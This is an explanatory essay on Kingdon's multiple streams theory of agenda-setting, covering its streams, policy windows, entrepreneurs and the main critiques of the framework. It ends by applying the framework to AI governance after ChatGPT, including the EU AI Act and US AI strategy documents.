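# Kingdon's multiple streams framework and AI policy windows

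## The three streams: how Kingdon explained what governments take up

The multiple streams framework is a theory of agenda-setting, the process by which some subjects win a government's serious attention while others wait. John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, published it in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why people in and around government attend to one subject at a given moment and pass over another that may matter just as much. He concluded that three things have to coincide: officials recognise a problem, specialists have a proposal ready, and the politics of the moment favour action. Kingdon called the processes behind these conditions streams, and he held that they are mostly independent of one another. They meet only occasionally, in short openings he called policy windows, usually because a persistent advocate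 (a "policy entrepreneur") brings them together. Policy analysts still organise their advice this way. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), for example, offers policymakers four strategies and bases the choice among them on the problem, the policy and the political context.

Kingdon distinguished the agenda from the alternatives. The agenda is the list of subjects that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time, and the alternatives are the proposals they seriously consider for dealing with those subjects. Rising medical costs can stay on the agenda for years while the alternatives shift from a cap on hospital charges to national health insurance and back. Presidents, their senior appointees, prominent members of Congress, the media and the parties do most to set the agenda, while a less visible group of researchers, congressional staff and career officials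 does most to determine which alternatives officials consider. A president can therefore get the whole government to pay attention to a subject and still have little say over which responses it considers. Kingdon also identified a shorter decision agenda, the subjects on which officials are about to act.

Kingdon's evidence came from the US federal government in the late 1970s, mainly from health and transport. Mucciaroni, in the 2013 handbook chapter *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, writes that Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people, while the figures usually given are 247 interviews and 23 case studies. Kingdon ran panel interviews over several years, so the number of interviews may not match the number of people. The method suits the question because officials can say what they are paying attention to, and repeated interviews let a researcher watch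 subjects rise and fade. But a few years of evidence, mainly from two policy fields in one national government, is a narrow base for a general theory.

### What Kingdon took from the garbage can

The framework owes its unusual structure to a theory about universities. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described what they called organised anarchies, which have three properties. Their preferences are inconsistent and ill-defined, and members often find out what they want by acting. Their technology is unclear, meaning that members don't understand how the organisation works and rely on trial and error. Their participation is fluid, meaning that members come and go, and the time they give to any one decision depends on their other commitments.

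In such a place, decisions often don't follow the textbook sequence of listing the options, working out the consequences, comparing them with the goals and choosing. Cohen and colleagues proposed four streams instead: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities. A choice opportunity is an occasion when the organisation has to produce a decision, such as a hiring or a budget. It is the garbage can of the title. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they have, and the outcome depends on the mix in the can. On this view, a solution is "somebody's product" and may be ready well before anyone has the problem.

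They turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. In each period the program attaches every active problem to whichever accessible choice is closest to being settled, and it assigns each participant's energy by the same rule. The organisation makes a choice as soon as

0.6 × (energy spent on the choice so far) ≥ *r* × (number of problems attached to it)

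Here 0.6 is a discount for how well the available solutions turn effort into results, and *r* is the energy that one problem requires: 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 for a light, moderate or heavy load. Participants supply 5.5 units a period, which makes 110 over the whole run and 66 after the discount. Twenty problems at 3.3 need exactly 66, so under a heavy load the organisation could solve them all only if nobody wasted any effort. Some waste is almost certain, because participants crowd onto the same choice. The right-hand side of the inequality can also fall because problems have moved elsewhere, in which case the organisation makes its choice without solving any of them.

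Kingdon drew most on the idea that solutions wait around for problems. The 1972 article describes this idea in its text, but its computer program barely includes it, representing solutions only by the coefficient of 0.6. Kingdon applied the verbal theory to Washington and altered it as he went. He kept the problems stream, turned solutions into a policy stream, and added a politics stream for elections, public mood and pressure groups. He dropped the separate stream for participants and turned the choice opportunity into the policy window. He also saw more order than the word "anarchy" implies. He thought that events within each stream follow fairly regular patterns and that most of the disorder lies in how the streams meet.

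The assumptions about decision-makers carried over. Their goals are ambiguous, their time is short, and the people involved keep changing. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that ambiguity means there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem, which is different from lacking facts. Over five decades, governments have understood tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal product that people are free to use, and as part of a public health epidemic. More research on lung cancer does not by itself settle which of these views a finance minister should take. An official with an hour for the subject will adopt one and leave the rest, and the choice depends partly on who happens to be involved that month.

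### The problem stream

For Kingdon, a condition is something people put up with, and it becomes a problem when they come to believe that government should do something about it. Mucciaroni points out, for example, that poverty in the United States stayed off the agenda for decades before the 1960s because people assumed that nothing could be done or that the poor had themselves to blame. Kingdon thought the step from condition to problem depended on people's values, on comparison (a country notices that it does worse than its neighbours) and on how people categorised the condition. He illustrated categorisation with travel for disabled people. A subsidised minibus service may be enough if this is a transport question, but every bus and station has to be accessible if it is a civil rights question.

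Officials learn of conditions partly through indicators, such as unemployment rates and crime figures. They notice when a figure worsens, but somebody still has to decide how high unemployment must be before it is unacceptable, and that threshold has changed over time. Officials also get feedback on existing programmes. A policy textbook from QUT, an Australian university, lists performance monitoring, research, casework and correspondence among the channels, along with informal ones like media reports and chance meetings. Personal experience can also draw attention to a problem. The textbook's example is Marshall Perron, a former Chief Minister of Australia's Northern Territory, who sought to legalise voluntary euthanasia and whose mother and a friend had both died painfully after long illnesses.

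The most dramatic route is the focusing event, a sudden event such as a disaster that draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem. The standard transport example is the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970. Washington had tolerated the decline of the railways, but the bankruptcy put rail service across the Northeast in doubt, which was harder to tolerate. *The Creation of Conrail* traces the response through four laws, beginning with the Regional Rail Reorganization Act in 1973 and ending with the Northeast Rail Service Act in 1981. Congress passed the first act three years after the bankruptcy and the last eleven years after it, and lawmakers were dealing with two problems, how to keep trains running in one region and how to repair the damage federal regulation had done to the industry. The collapse made rail urgent, but it can hardly explain by itself what Congress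 chose to do a decade later.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, discussing crises alongside powerful symbols and the personal experiences of policymakers. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied natural disasters, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the 1990s, defined it more strictly. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. Mowl (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, gives the remaining criteria, which are that the harm falls on a particular area or community of interest and that the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time. The timing matters because officials and industry can prepare their account of what happened if they hear first. If everybody hears at once, weaker groups that want change get media attention they would otherwise struggle to attract. Penn Central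 is a doubtful case by this standard, since creditors and regulators tend to see a bankruptcy coming. The release of ChatGPT is even more doubtful, since it caused no sudden harm in any one place.

Many disasters change nothing, as the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* warns. Birkland traced an event's effect first to the media attention it gets, which depends on how many people it affects, how rare it is, how large the local media market is and how visible the damage is. Events also have more effect where the policy field is well organised, experts support change, and rival coalitions are less polarised.

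### The policy stream

Proposals come from communities of specialists, including researchers, congressional staff, people in planning and budget offices, academics and analysts working for interest groups. Kingdon compared the ideas circulating among them to molecules in the "primeval soup" that biologists imagine existed before life began. In the passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he describes specialists trying out ideas over lunch, circulating papers, giving testimony and drafting bills, sometimes for years. Wholly new ideas are less common than new combinations of old ones.

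Kingdon called the slow part of this work "softening up". Advocates float an idea, get a sympathetic legislator to introduce a bill that may have no chance of passing, listen to the objections, then amend the draft and float it again. Even if the bill fails, this process gets specialists and officials used to the proposal, so it no longer sounds strange when an opportunity arrives.

Most ideas die along the way. Those that last have to meet certain tests, and Kingdon's were these:

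- technical feasibility: whether the thing would work as intended, and whether administrators could actually run it
- value acceptability: whether it fits the values of the specialists and, beyond them, the political culture
- tolerable cost
- likely political support: whether the public would go along with it and elected officials would be receptive

A proposal can be the best available on its merits and still fail the second or fourth test. The comparison with natural selection is also a little misleading, because a specialist, unlike a molecule, can anticipate a refusal from Congress and drop a proposal before Congress hears of it. The last test brings politics into the policy stream, and critics of the framework have emphasized connections like this.

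### The politics stream

The politics stream consists of the national mood, organised forces and turnover in office. The national mood is the sense among officials that much of the country is thinking along similar lines. They gather it from letters, meetings, journalists and one another as well as from polls, and their belief affects the agenda even if it is wrong. Organised forces are the interest groups, movements and parties whose support or opposition officials try to weigh. Turnover, through an election or a new committee chair, can put one subject on the agenda and remove another within weeks, even though neither problem has changed.

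Kingdon thought that the national mood and elections together did more to set agendas than interest groups, which were better at blocking a subject or changing the alternatives once it was on the agenda. He also noticed that politicians reach agreement by bargaining, whereas specialists in the policy stream try to persuade each other.

The privatisation of state-owned companies in Britain and France, which the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis studied in the 1990s, illustrates all three streams. Government budgets were under strain and the public resisted new taxes. Policymakers had come to see selling the companies as workable and compatible with their values. Then parties with no attachment to public enterprise took office. Mucciaroni notes that in some of the cases, specialists had worked out the solution before the problem it was eventually used to address had emerged. This is hard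 to explain with a theory in which governments first find a problem and then search for an answer.

### Do the streams really run apart?

The framework is distinctive largely because it treats the streams as mostly independent. A step-by-step account would be enough if governments noticed problems, commissioned solutions and then looked for votes. Kingdon allowed only "hints of connection" between the streams before they join, because different people and forces drive each one, on different schedules. Problems come and go as conditions change, specialists spend years on favourite proposals regardless of the news, and elections and budgets follow their own timetables.

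Mucciaroni criticized the model in the journal *Polity* in 1992, and in the later chapter he argues that each pair of streams is linked. Experts consider what politicians want, including re-election, when they design proposals, and they choose the provisions and packaging to win support and quieten opponents. Problems also change politics. When fuel prices rose sharply in the mid-1970s, businesses that shipped goods by truck joined liberal consumer groups to press for trucking deregulation. Problems and solutions are linked as well. Treasury tax experts first argued for closing tax loopholes because the income tax was unfair, and fairness remained a main reason for the reform long after others had taken it up to deal with complexity and economic inefficiency. Generous loopholes created in 1981 then cost so much revenue that by the mid-1980s a bipartisan coalition wanted to trade them for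 lower rates. Mucciaroni suggests that the subjects that reach the agenda may be precisely those for which advocates had already built such links, in which case much of what looks like luck in Kingdon's version would be strategy.

These cases show that the streams are sometimes connected, but not how often, and Mucciaroni grants that experts do sometimes have the solution first. Settling the question would require systematic evidence, and there is little of it. Google Scholar listed 6,650 citations of Kingdon's book by June 2011, but according to Mucciaroni, few studies had seriously used the model or tested hypotheses drawn from it.

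Scott Robinson and Warren Eller ran one such test in 2010. They surveyed the superintendents of Texas school districts about who took part in local policymaking on violence prevention programmes. They reasoned that if the streams are separate, participants who work on the problem should be less likely to work on solutions, and specialists should dominate the work on solutions. They found that participants in one stream were much more likely to take part in the other, and that the involvement of elites did not crowd out teachers and parents.

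This undermines the claim that different people run each stream, at least in school districts. Its bearing on Kingdon's own study is less clear, because one would expect to see the same few people at every meeting in a small school district, but not in the federal government. Kingdon's argument also depends less on the overlap in membership that Robinson and Eller measured than on whether solutions are devised in response to problems. He already allowed for overlap when he wrote of participants who drift in and out, carrying "their pet problems and solutions with them". One person can work on a problem and a solution without having devised the solution for that problem.

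Michael McLendon's 2003 study addresses that question more directly, and its findings favour Kingdon. McLendon examined how the decentralisation of higher education reached the agenda in three US states, using 61 interviews among other material. He found that the streams had a "surprising degree of independence", though they were "not entirely unrelated". The decentralisation plans existed before the problem they ended up addressing. McLendon compared Kingdon's garbage can model with two older theories, one in which policymakers weigh all the options rationally and one in which policy moves by small steps, and found that it explained the cases better than either. But he did not test a version with connected streams, of the kind Mucciaroni proposes.

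Defenders of the framework, including Zahariadis, reply instead that independence is an analytical assumption and was never a literal description. Cohen and colleagues had already written that their own streams were "not completely independent of each other" but could be viewed as if they were. Assuming separation stops researchers from presuming that every solution answers a problem, so they have to look for the link. That seems a fair defence of a research method, but it makes the framework harder to test. Mucciaroni already complains that nobody could falsify the model as a whole, because an agenda consists by definition of what decision makers regard as problems, so a non-problem can never be on it. If independence is also a stipulation, the Texas result cannot count against it and the findings from the three states cannot count in its favour. The assumption is also easier to accept for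 the early stage, when subjects are competing for attention, than for the later one, when the same officials are drafting a bill and considering the problem, the remedy and the vote count together.

Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, try to strengthen the case for separate streams by identifying who is in each one. They argue that streams which "flow and interact" explain little until one knows who is doing what. They assign the problem stream to epistemic communities, groups of scientists and other experts who share an understanding of some problem. They assign the policy stream to instrument constituencies, people who support a particular policy tool regardless of the problem it is meant to solve. Their main example is the advocates of emissions trading. Advocacy coalitions, whose members share political beliefs and fight rival coalitions to get their choices adopted,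 drive the politics stream. They expect the first two groups to stay closely connected while officials work out the details of a policy, and the coalitions to be less active until the decision, when they become heavily involved again.

This is an improvement because a researcher can look for these groups and check whether they are distinct, but it does not yet show that they are. Mukherjee and Howlett call the amount of overlap an empirical question, and their own categories overlap. They allow political partisans into the epistemic communities, and they class think tanks as instrument constituencies while describing them as a source of basic information about society, which sounds like work on problems. An organisation that publishes research on a danger, drafts the bill to deal with it and lobbies for the votes would belong to all three groups.

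## Policy windows, coupling and policy entrepreneurs

A policy window is a short period in which advocates can get a proposal or problem onto the decision agenda. Kingdon compared it to the launch window of a space mission. In Steffen Brunner's summary, quoted in Hudson's *Policy Windows*, a mission that misses its window has to wait until the alignment is right again. Advocates who miss a policy window also have to wait, but nobody can predict most policy windows years ahead, as engineers can with launch windows.

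### How windows open and close

Windows open in the problem stream or the politics stream, so a new proposal, however good, does not open one. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer write in *Travelling Far and Wide* (2022) that a worsening indicator, a crisis or feedback can open a "problem window". They add that a government is very likely to act once it thinks the problem threatens its re-election. A "political window" opens when a government changes or when officials sense a swing in the national mood.

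The advocate's task depends on which kind of window has opened. After a crisis, officials want a solution to a problem, so the advocate has to show that a proposal would help. After an election, new office-holders look for ways to carry out their programme, so the advocate has to show that the proposal fits the programme and find a problem for it to solve. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) uses Zahariadis's terms, "consequential coupling" for the first case and "doctrinal coupling" for the second.

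Real cases often mix political and problem windows. SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study guide to Kingdon's book, outlines his account of Ronald Reagan's 1981 budget. Think tanks had spent years on the proposals, politics had turned sharply conservative, and David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, was a key entrepreneur. A procedure called reconciliation let Congress vote on the whole spending package at once. This looks like a political window, but an analyst who started from the country's high inflation, stagnant economy and growing deficit would call it a problem window.

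Some policy windows open on schedule. Elections fall on known dates, budgets come round every year, and many US laws authorise a programme for a fixed number of years, after which Congress has to take it up again. Federal highway spending is authorised this way, so anyone with an idea about transport can prepare an amendment for the next renewal. Other windows open without warning, after accidents, scandals or sudden resignations. Even scheduled windows are only partly predictable, because advocates know when an election will be held but not who will win.

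Kingdon gave five reasons why windows close:

- Participants feel they have dealt with the problem, whether or not the law they passed does much about it.
- They try to get action, fail, and don't want to spend more time or political capital on it.
- The event that opened the window fades from view.
- The people change, as when a sympathetic minister or committee chair leaves.
- Nobody has a proposal ready.

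A window can close once policymakers feel they have dealt with the problem, so a token measure can close it as effectively as a thorough one. This is awkward for advocates who are offered a weak compromise. A window can also close because no proposal is ready. Kingdon's example was Bill Clinton's health care initiative of 1993. The problem was prominent and the politics were favourable, but specialists had not settled on a proposal, and the subject had difficulty moving from the general agenda to the decision agenda. Brookings warns that even when a workable proposal exists, the window may close before there is enough evidence for it. Drafting and testing a proposal can take years, so advocates usually need to start before the window opens.

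### Coupling: the case of health maintenance organisations

One of Kingdon's cases was the rise of health maintenance organisations, or HMOs, in the early 1970s. An HMO charges each member a fixed fee in advance and provides whatever care the member needs. Most American doctors at the time charged for each visit and procedure, so they earned more by providing more care. An HMO keeps what it does not spend, which gives it a reason to prevent illness and avoid unnecessary treatment. Critics later complained that this also gave HMOs a reason to avoid some necessary treatment.

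The problem was the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for elderly and poor people that Congress had created in 1965. Spending on them was rising much faster than officials had expected. The Nixon administration also faced political pressure to respond. Senator Edward Kennedy and the trade unions were campaigning for national health insurance, and the administration wanted an alternative that left medicine in private hands.

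A solution already existed in the prepaid group practices that the industrialist Henry Kaiser and others had run for decades. Paul Ellwood, a paediatric neurologist unhappy with the American medical system, had spent years developing a model of reform inspired by them. According to Remapping Debate's *Managed cost, mismanaged care*, the Nixon administration asked him in 1970 to consult on a health reform proposal. Ellwood offered it the prepaid practice under a new name, and most accounts credit him with coining "health maintenance organization". The name probably helped, because organised medicine had fought prepaid group practice for years and "health maintenance" sounded like something else. Ellwood published his case in 1971. Nixon asked Congress to support HMOs that year and signed the Health Maintenance Organization Act in December 1973.

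Ellwood coupled the streams by presenting an existing arrangement as the answer to the government's worry about rising costs, in a form that a Republican administration could accept. Officials could have capped hospital charges instead of promoting HMOs, and an advocate of caps with Ellwood's access might have persuaded them to.

It is less clear how much of this was Ellwood's doing. The administration went to him, which resembles what Herweg and colleagues, borrowing a term from Robert Ackrill and Adrian Kay, call "commissioning," in which a policymaker picks a proposal that suits the moment, and with it the person who will argue for it. If Ellwood had been unavailable, officials might well have found someone else who admired Kaiser's plans. Almost four years also passed between the consultation and the law, so the idea of a short window fits how HMOs got onto the agenda better than how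 they got through Congress. Congress also added requirements on benefits and enrolment that made the plans more expensive, and had to relax some of them in 1976.

A coupling can succeed politically even if the solution fits the problem badly. In Kingdon's account of the Tax Reform Act of 1986, public anger about high taxes was coupled with proposals for a simpler and fairer tax code that Senator Bill Bradley and others had worked on for years. The resulting law only partly addressed the anger.

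### What makes an entrepreneur effective

Kingdon found that successful entrepreneurs had some claim to be heard. It might come from expertise, as Ellwood's did, from an ability to speak for others, as a union leader can, or from a position of authority, such as a committee chair. They also had political connections or skill in negotiation. Above all, they were persistent and spent years on softening up with little result. Building on this, Herweg and colleagues hypothesize that entrepreneurs are more likely to couple the streams during an open window if they have more access to the main policymakers, are more persistent and negotiate well.

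Most of the evidence for this comes from case studies of successful reforms. These studies find persistent advocates, but researchers rarely study equally persistent advocates whose window never opened. An experiment can avoid this bias, and at least one has been done on AI policy.

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on state legislators in the United States. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 legislators, assigning each at random to one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information or, as the control, basic background on the think tank, and framed AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition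 error. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the control, and treats the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic framings also did equally well. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and among legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

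These are relative increases, so a rise from 3% of offices to 4% would count as 33%. Clicking a link also takes far less commitment than sponsoring a bill. Because every message came from the same think tank, the experiment could not show whether a better-known or better-connected sender would have had more effect, as Kingdon's claims about standing and connections would predict. The experiment does give some reason to doubt that technical evidence is the best way to get a legislator's attention, even on a technical subject.

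Entrepreneurs also benefit from what Kingdon called spillover, where success on one subject makes success on a neighbouring one easier. Politicians want to repeat a winning formula, and advocates can reuse the coalition and the arguments. In the standard example, Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, then trucking and the railways in 1980. Spillover is probably not the whole explanation, because the coalition for trucking deregulation dated from the mid-1970s.

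### The Overton window and punctuated equilibrium

Kingdon's policy window, which people sometimes confuse with the Overton window, is a period of time. The Overton window, named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, is the range of policies that politicians can support without voters regarding them as extreme. Closing tax loopholes was well inside the Overton window for years before 1986 but still had to wait for a policy window. A crisis may also open a policy window while the proposal that some specialists prefer is still too radical for any politician to support. The closest thing in Kingdon's model to the Overton window is the test of value acceptability in the policy stream.

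Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones published their theory of punctuated equilibrium in 1993 to explain why policy on most subjects hardly changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. They argue that a small group of officials and interest groups keeps control of a subject by presenting it in a way that gives outsiders little reason to get involved, for instance as a technical matter. When people stop accepting that picture, new participants arrive and policy can change quickly. The theory describes a pattern over decades, while a policy window is a single opportunity that may pass without any change in policy. Kingdon thought the two ideas were compatible. According to SuperSummary, he held that agendas change in jumps, as punctuated equilibrium would suggest, while proposals develop gradually.

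### Windows seen in hindsight

After a law passes, an analyst can always find a policy window to explain it, because there must have been some problem, some proposal and enough political support. If the bill had failed, the same analyst could say that the window closed early or that the policy entrepreneur lacked skill. If nobody can identify a window until the outcome is known, the concept fits any outcome and can't be used to predict whether a bill will pass.

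Mucciaroni also complains that the model is better at explaining when agendas change than how or why. He attributes this to its focus on temporary conditions, such as a crisis, a fashionable solution or a new majority, rather than on things that change slowly. The Depression, for example, cannot explain why only some of the governments that faced it in the 1930s considered Keynesian spending a plausible response. Part of the reason was which institutions ran economic policy and whether they gave Keynesian economists access to decision-makers.

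The way researchers use the framework has made the difficulty worse. The International Public Policy Association cites a figure of more than 30,000 citations for the various editions of Kingdon's book. In a 2016 review, Michael Jones and colleagues examined 311 journal articles from 2000 to 2013 that applied the framework, covering 65 countries and 22 policy areas. DeLeo and colleagues quote their conclusion that researchers shared a vocabulary but did not always define the terms in the same way. If one study counts every election as a window and another counts only elections that led to reform, their results cannot be combined. In a companion review the same year, Paul Cairney and Jones found that many applications used Kingdon's terms to organise a case but contributed little to the theory.

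The hindsight objection is right about much of this practice but overstated as a criticism of the concept, because Kingdon's definition allows a window to open and close without any change in policy, as in the Clinton case. A researcher can therefore define windows by the events that open them, record those events before the outcome is known, and check whether subjects reach the decision agenda more often during windows than outside them. This requires many cases, including periods when nothing happened.

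Testing the framework requires explicit hypotheses, and its defenders have been writing them. Herweg and colleagues set out sixteen for autocracies alone. One is that a political window should open in an autocracy only after a change of leader, a change in other leading positions, or a shift in the mood of the nation or of the group that keeps the leader in power. A researcher could refute this by finding political windows that opened without any of these events. Another is that coupling, even in an autocracy, is more likely to succeed if important interest groups do not oppose it. Herweg and colleagues support this hypothesis with the case of China's rules on urban demolition, where the property industry and local governments twice blocked a reform.

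Others among the sixteen hypotheses are weaker. Herweg and colleagues expect that the more politically relevant an autocrat considers a condition, the more likely he or she is to attend to it. This is close to true by definition unless researchers can measure what the autocrat thinks separately from what the autocrat does. Nearly all the hypotheses are also about likelihood, so a single case can't refute them. *The multiple streams framework beyond democracies* (van den Dool and Schlaufer, 2024) reviews 101 articles that apply the framework to autocracies, and its priorities for future research include moving on from case studies.

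Another reply is to separate agenda setting from decision-making. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, count the framework's extension to later stages of policymaking among the main advances of the past decade. In this version, success in setting the agenda opens a second, "decision" window. A political entrepreneur, who must hold an elected leadership position, then tries to assemble a majority through concessions, package deals and manipulation. In parliamentary systems the governing parties dominate this process, and a government with a secure majority can often pass what it proposes, whereas a US president cannot count on doing so. The distinction makes the framework more precise, because a bill that reaches a vote and fails counts as a success in agenda setting but a failure in decision-making. But each additional window also gives analysts another way to accommodate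 results that don't fit the framework.

Cairney (2024), in *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, expects the more rigorous version of the framework, with its better hypotheses, to appeal to a small core of specialists but not to the much larger number of researchers who have so far used only Kingdon's original work. That seems likely, since the original is popular partly because it is easy to apply to almost anything.

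### When nobody knows what would work

Hemesath and Wenzelburger raise a different objection, that the framework neglects cases in which no worked-out solution exists. Kingdon's policymakers have too much information and too many ways of interpreting it, which Hemesath and Wenzelburger call interpretative ambiguity. They use the term epistemic ambiguity for cases in which people know too little to say what the problem is or which data would help.

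Their example is a coastal city where the sea level suddenly rises. At first officials don't know whether the change is permanent, what caused it or which neighbourhoods are at risk, and they have to decide what to measure before they can find out. At this stage the policy stream contains no usable proposals. Once some data arrive, the argument turns to whether to build sea walls or restrict housing, and whether the evidence is good enough to act on, which is the kind of dispute Kingdon described.

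On Kingdon's account, a policy window that opens when no proposal is ready should close without action. Hemesath and Wenzelburger argue that governments may act anyway, especially if a focusing event has drawn public attention to the issue. Policymakers then fall back on a rule of thumb such as the precautionary principle, under which they guard against a serious possible harm before the evidence is conclusive. Their choice of rule depends on their own values, the national culture and the circumstances. New findings can easily upset the resulting policy.

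The model does not account for solutions improvised after a problem appears, but it will be hard to tell these from old solutions applied to a new problem. In early 2020 governments knew little about the coronavirus when they closed borders and schools. But quarantine is centuries old, and some governments had pandemic plans on file. A researcher would need to know what a country's officials had drafted before the outbreak to tell whether its response was improvised.

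## Did ChatGPT open a policy window? AI governance from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of 2023, the European Union had agreed on rules for the kind of model behind it, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety. The multiple streams framework suggests that this happened because ChatGPT opened a policy window. The strength of this explanation depends on what governments were already doing about AI and how much of the new activity lasted.

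### Washington before ChatGPT

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had collected on AI.gov. He read about 2,300 pages and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for problems, solutions, events and ways of framing AI. He sorted most of these codes into "traditional" ones, about growth, security and skilled workers, and "transformative" ones, about matters such as fairness and rights, with a "hybrid" group in between.

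Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as innovation (59) and far more than geopolitics (37). But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. The gap was wider in the specific problems and solutions the documents named. Although 41 documents mentioned fairness and bias, all five transformative problems together made up only about 16% of problem mentions. Four traditional remedies made up 53% of the solutions: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training. When officials discussed trust, they often valued it because a suspicious public would be slow to adopt AI.

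Schiff explains the gap partly with Kingdon's criteria for which proposals survive. Some ethical aims lacked technical feasibility. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidelines for industry, reported in 2019 that people agreed ethics should figure in AI standards but that it was "not clear how that should be done". Other aims, such as redistributing income, probably failed on value acceptability. Agencies also kept to their usual work, so the road safety regulator could take up self-driving car crashes but not inequality.

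A single researcher did all the coding, and nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so the study offers little evidence about Congress or lobbying. The result also depends on the categories. Schiff counts privacy, safety and transparency as hybrid because officials tended to discuss them as means to other ends, and a reader who classed them as ethical would find a less lopsided agenda. Under either classification, officials had plenty of ethical concerns and few worked-out responses. This is the most important finding here because it means that Kingdon's policy stream held few developed proposals in the US two years before ChatGPT.

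### A focusing event without a disaster

ChatGPT's release meets some of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event because it was sudden and the public and policymakers learned of it at the same time. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Officials could also try it themselves, which resembles the personal experience that Kingdon counted among the ways a problem gets noticed.

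Unlike an oil spill, which does obvious harm, ChatGPT's release did no harm to any particular place or community, and people disagreed about whether it revealed a future harm. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Other people saw the same chatbot as a way to save office workers time.

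Schiff's study offers some reason to relax the requirement that a focusing event cause harm. Before 2020 there had been scandals over wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes, but the federal documents hardly mentioned them. About 96% of the focusing events they did mention were traditional ones, such as technical advances and adoption by industry. If officials were already reacting more to what AI could do than to whom it had hurt, a striking demonstration could plausibly play the role that a disaster plays in other fields. But this result depends on a deliberately loose definition of focusing events, which includes even AI victories in games. Almost any well-publicised product launch would meet that definition, so it barely distinguishes focusing events from other news.

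It seems reasonable to call ChatGPT a focusing event in Kingdon's loose sense, provided there is separate evidence that official attention rose, and there is some. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* (2024) examines the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). These were the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the OECD and the British summit, and they all came after ChatGPT's launch.

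### Did the companies gain most?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, also call ChatGPT a focusing event, but they argue that it accelerated the concentration of power in large technology companies. This reverses Birkland's expectation that sudden events help weaker groups, though OpenAI, unlike an oil company facing a spill, chose when the event would happen.

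Khanal and colleagues argue that the companies influence all three of Kingdon's streams. In the problem stream, the companies hire leading researchers, fund academic work, and run the platforms and advertising markets on which journalism depends, so they influence which conditions people see as problems. In the policy stream, governments find the companies' products technically feasible because the companies already own the digital infrastructure, and acceptable because officials tend to favour technical and market solutions. In the politics stream, the companies lobby, finance political actors and exchange staff with government. Khanal and colleagues add a technology stream, which the companies dominate, and conclude that the independence of the other streams is compromised.

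This is good evidence that the companies have resources and access in every stream. It is weaker evidence that they influenced decisions, because showing influence requires comparing what they wanted with what they got. It is weaker still as evidence of ChatGPT's role. DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* highlights two of the examples, and both predate ChatGPT. Google dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020, and Amazon's link with *The Washington Post* dates from 2013, when Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, bought the newspaper. Showing that ChatGPT sped up a trend already well under way would require a before-and-after comparison.

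The same researchers have since become more cautious. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) argue that the companies work across all the streams, all stages of policymaking and many policy fields at once, but that institutional and political constraints limit the effects. In NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, Taeihagh adds that public backlash can still stop them.

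### Europe: a bill already on the table

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal regulated AI by its use. Software for screening job applicants would face strict duties because it could do serious damage, while a spam filter would not. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which can be used in thousands of ways and so have no single level of risk.

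The gap was known before ChatGPT's release. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed it out in a consultation in August 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI that November, and France developed the idea in 2022. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape these provisions, so he has a reason to stress how early they began. But the Council's record supports his account. The position it adopted on 6 December 2022 already covered general-purpose AI, and member states cannot have negotiated that in the six days after ChatGPT's release.

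The Council's version left the Commission to decide later how the rules for high-risk systems would apply. The Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, with a dedicated regime for "foundation models", the large models on which developers build other systems. Uuk attributes the urgency to ChatGPT. This is the strongest evidence that ChatGPT changed the law. The problem and a rough proposal already existed, and the new attention led the Parliament to write detailed duties where the Council had deferred the question.

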